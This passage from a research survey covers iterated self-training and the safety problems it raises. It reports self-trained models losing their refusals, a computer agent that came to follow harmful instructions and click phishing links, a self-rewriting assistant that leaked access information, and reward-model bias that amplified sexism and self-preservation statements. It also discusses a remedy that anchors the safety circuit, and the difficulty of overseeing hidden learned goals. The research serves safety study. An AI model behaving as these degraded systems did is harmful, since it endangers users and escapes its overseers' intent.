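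| To match its current self with a cue (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | Previous update | Rise to 94% and 97% |

Carrying weights forward from one round to the next made little difference to plain imitation. The loops that reliably changed a model carried weights forward and also pushed the model in some direction every round, either away from the original model or towards how it answers when given a cue. Without such a push, the model is learning to copy its own behaviour, and its copying errors have no consistent direction. The weights still need to be carried forward, because otherwise each push has to start over.

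A small model of the preference loop makes this clearer. Let $r_j$ be the odds that the model in round $j$ shows a trait in an answer, divided by the original model's odds. Take the pairs in which exactly one answer shows the trait. The preferred answer comes from the latest model and the rejected one from the original, so the odds that the trait is on the preferred side are exactly $r_{j-1}$ to 1. Suppose that a round of training multiplies the odds in the model it starts from by $r_{j-1}^{\,s}$, where $s$ depends on the strength of the training. Then

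$$r_j = r_{j-1}^{\,1+s}\ \text{(weights carried forward)}, \qquad r_j = r_{j-1}^{\,s}\ \text{(restarted)}$$

In an invented example, the original model shows the trait in 10% of its answers, the first trained model has twice those odds, and $s = 0.5$. With weights carried forward, the share rises from 18% to 24%, 35%, 54% and 79%. With restarts, it falls from 18% to 14%, 12% and 11%. In the earlier model of how errors accumulate, the correction factor $c$ would be 1.5 with weights carried forward and 0.5 with restarts. Restarting isn't always safe, because the trait would still grow if $s$ were above 1.

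Roe and colleagues also found that growth usually made the models worse at writing. After imitation training, the superstitious model ended up producing almost nothing but lucky emojis, which a developer would notice. The preference loop is more worrying because the judge still rated the answers as fairly coherent, although the sentences became very short. The evidence is limited to small data sets and 12 test questions per trait, and it covers only personality and opinion. These are closer to what a model values than refusals are, but a model that sounds contemptuous of people isn't necessarily working against them.

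In Christiano's loop, each round starts from the previous round's weights, and the overseer influences every round through decisions meant to improve the answers. If his argument is right, this influence moves the model towards what people want, and the method works because the influence accumulates. These experiments show that a small, consistent influence can accumulate into a large change in a loop, but they give no reason to expect the influence to be good.

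### Loops that optimise a score

Loops with an outside score push the model most consistently, and the score usually measures only ability. Shao and colleagues tested models trained with Absolute Zero on programming problems the models had set themselves. Every model became less safe on standard sets of harmful requests. When Shao and colleagues ran the training themselves and measured safety every 10 steps, it declined gradually over 200 steps.

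These models, though, had begun as base and coding models rather than as assistants trained to refuse. A base model mostly continues text, and it may fail to help with a harmful request simply because it follows instructions poorly. Training that makes it better at solving problems could remove this accidental safety without changing any intention. Shao and colleagues have stronger evidence from two other systems that started from tuned models. One, an agent that operates a computer, had refused harmful instructions and avoided suspicious websites. After choosing its own practice tasks and learning from them, it carried out the instructions and clicked on phishing links.

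In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) ran Absolute Zero's method on three small models that already refused harmful requests. They also used EVOL-RL, which trains a model on mathematics without giving it correct solutions. The models refused 96% to 99% of harmful requests at first and about 70% to 75% after 500 training steps, with most of the loss in the first 200. They trained one model for 5,000 steps, after which it refused 61%. Its refusal rate fell 23 percentage points in the first 500 steps and 14 in the next 4,500, so the decline slowed considerably but didn't stop.

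Neither score rewarded the models for helping with harmful requests. They seem to have lost their refusals as a side effect of learning mathematics and programming, as one would expect of a habit that training no longer maintains. A model that had turned against its developers might have been more careful to keep refusing.

Some failures are closer to misunderstanding what the user wants. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) studied personal assistants that rewrite their own instructions, memory procedures and tools, but not their weights. In one example, an assistant adopted a rule that had been useful for an earlier task. It later followed that rule and disclosed access information that the recipient didn't need. An otherwise identical assistant that couldn't rewrite itself kept the information private. The researchers deliberately searched for such cases, so the results can't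 show how common they are. But the results do show how an agent can go wrong by generalising from honest feedback, with no malicious user and no wish to cause harm, which counting refusals would miss.

### Holding part of the network in place

Liu and colleagues' remedy is to let most of the network change while preserving the part responsible for refusals. They find this part with *transcoders*, auxiliary networks that break a layer's activity into a large number of features, of which only a few are active at once. For each feature with activity $f$, they calculate

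$$\alpha = f\,\frac{\partial \log \pi(\text{refusal}\mid x)}{\partial f}$$

which estimates how much the feature contributes to a refusal of request $x$. If a feature has an activity of 3, and each additional unit would raise the logarithm of the refusal probability by 0.2, its score is 0.6. The features with high average scores on harmful requests form the "safety circuit". It contained between 1.2% and 1.8% of all features.

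They then tested whether the circuit really matters. Switching it off in one model reduced refusals of new harmful requests from 96% to 49%. Changing a random set of features of the same size had no consistent effect. During self-training, a penalty discourages changes in the circuit's activity, so the model maximises

$$\text{task score} - \lambda\,\times\,\text{change in the circuit}$$

With this penalty, the models still refused more than 95% of harmful requests and improved almost as much as before. In a larger test, a model with 9 billion parameters refused 98.5% of harmful requests with the penalty and 69.9% without it. Its ability score was 64.6 with the penalty and 64.7 without it. Rewarding safe answers instead of using the penalty preserved fewer refusals and slowed the gains in ability.

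Too strong a penalty makes a model refuse harmless requests as well. At the strength the researchers recommend for one model, such refusals stayed below 18%, which would still annoy many users. The researchers also report the strength inconsistently. They give $\lambda = 0.1$ for the main experiments but say elsewhere that 0.5 gave only about 90% refusals and that they used 0.8. Someone trying to reproduce the results would have to find out which value works.

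Liu and colleagues also prove a bound. If the measured change in the circuit is at most $\epsilon$, the average probability of refusing changes by at most

$$C\sqrt{\epsilon}$$

where $C$ depends on the size of the circuit and on how sensitive the network is. Because of the square root, the change in the circuit has to be 100 times smaller to make the bound 10 times tighter. The theorem assumes that the penalty has succeeded in keeping $\epsilon$ small, that feature activity has an upper limit, and that small changes in the weights cause only small changes in the features.

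The proof also assumes that refusals depend mainly on the circuit, and in the same way before and after training. This assumption is harder to justify, which makes the guarantee weaker than the experimental results. The researchers treat it as something to check by experiment, but their own test supports it only partly, since the model still refused about half of the requests with the circuit switched off. The penalty on the circuit also wouldn't prevent later layers from learning to respond differently to the same circuit activity.

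A fixed reference also helped in Diplomacy, where an unchanging model of human play kept agents from drifting during self-play. Human play includes much of what people expect from a partner, whereas the safety circuit preserves only the mechanism behind one behaviour. Researchers could find that circuit only because they knew which behaviour to look for, and nobody knows how to find a circuit for trying to do what the overseer wants.

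### A bias that comes with better answers

Even an overseer who compares answers every round can strengthen a behavior they never wanted. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two answers, a reward model learns their preferences, and the language model is trained to earn high rewards. The comparison records which answer people preferred but not why. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) exploited this by training a model to give good answers that mention "AI" and poor answers that don't.

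An automated judge ranked the model's answers by how helpful and harmless they were. When two answers differed in little besides the word "AI", the judge ranked the one without it higher 79% of the time. But in 41% of the resulting training pairs only the better answer contained the word, and in 0.12% only the worse one did, so the reward model learned to favour the word along with quality. After training, the share of answers that mentioned "AI" had risen from 19% to nearly 100%. Human raters' choices showed the same pattern. The method also strengthened more serious biases, including sexism, brand promotion and statements about self-preservation, when the researchers used the reward model to pick the best of several answers.

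Repeated feedback can reduce this bias, but it took several rounds in an experiment by Hahm and colleagues. They used iterative RLHF, in which people compare answers from the latest model and a new reward model trains on the old and new comparisons together. They restarted the language model from its original version each round. The bias grew as quickly in the second and third rounds as in the first, then more slowly in the fourth. By the fifth, the process had largely suppressed it, but the quality of the answers also improved more slowly.

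The bias disappeared because new pairs of answers gradually diluted the old ones. By then nearly every answer from the trained model contained the word, so both answers in a new pair usually had it, and the comparison couldn't favour it. Nobody had discovered the bias or objected to it. Dilution is a weak defence, since in another test a set of comparisons in which only 5% favoured the word produced about as much bias as the original set.

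The experiment qualifies the results on restarting. Roe and colleagues recommend restarts to stop traits from building up, and they probably help when the trait is only in the weights. Here the trait was in the comparisons, so it came straight back after a restart from the original model.

Hahm and colleagues built the link between bias and quality into their model, and they say it is unknown whether such links arise in ordinary training. The increase in bias depended on the size of the link. When biased answers were only slightly better, picking the best of 16 answers raised the bias from 11% to 33%, and when they were no better, the bias didn't rise. In Christiano's loop, an overseer who rewrites an answer can leave out an irrelevant word, while one who only chooses between finished answers has to accept that word along with the rest of the answer. This is a reason to prefer imitation to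 approval where both are possible.

### Does copying a search create a searcher?

A learned optimiser's goal may stay hidden throughout training, unlike refusals and biases, which are visible in a model's answers. Training a network to predict the outcome of a search like AlphaGo Zero's might be especially likely to produce a learned optimiser, because the network could make those predictions by learning to search.

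The trained network in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero, can choose a move in a single pass, without tree search, so researchers can check whether the network itself looks ahead. In 2024, Jenner and colleagues found that such a network's internal activity represents good future moves and that its choice of the current move depends on this information. In positions with one clearly best line of play, a simple probe could identify the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

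Copying a search can give a network some ability to look ahead, even though training only compared its outputs with the search's. This supports one step of the argument about learned optimisers but falls well short of supporting the rest. A network can represent the best line without comparing many lines, and nobody found a separate goal inside this one. The network uses its look-ahead to predict good moves, which is what its developers wanted.

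Later work found that such networks don't always play the best move they find. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Sandmann and colleagues of puzzles with a single winning move. In a smaller network of this type, the middle layers often identified the winning move, but the final layer replaced it with a safer one. Changing the network's internal activity to counteract this preference for safer moves restored the winning move in most of these cases. Miłosz and colleagues studied a stronger network, and in 71% of the puzzles that network failed, the winning move was its second choice.

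They suggest this happens because imitating a search is the wrong training target for a player that can't search. Visit counts record how often the search examined each move, which is only a rough guide to the best move for a network playing alone. The training positions also come from games played with search, so a network that plays without it gets into positions it has rarely seen. A network that copies an amplified team has both problems. The team may be able to take an ambitious first step because it will check the next one carefully, but the copy learns the step without the checking. The copy could start with the team's aims and still act in ways the team would never have chosen.

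Miłosz and colleagues tried to correct the mismatch by having the network play itself without search and learn from its own estimates of who would win. A penalty kept it from abandoning moves that the original network had rated highly. In about 2,000 steps, its accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and its playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly. When they trained the network only on puzzles, it made the largest gains on tactical tests but lost about 260 Elo points in play. A developer who judged by the tests alone would have picked the worse player, and refusal tests could similarly mislead a developer about intent.

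When a winning move was overruled, an overseer who saw only the network's chosen move would conclude that it had missed the win, even though part of the network had found it. For informed oversight, the overseer would need to know this too, and in this case discovering it took a study of the network's individual layers.
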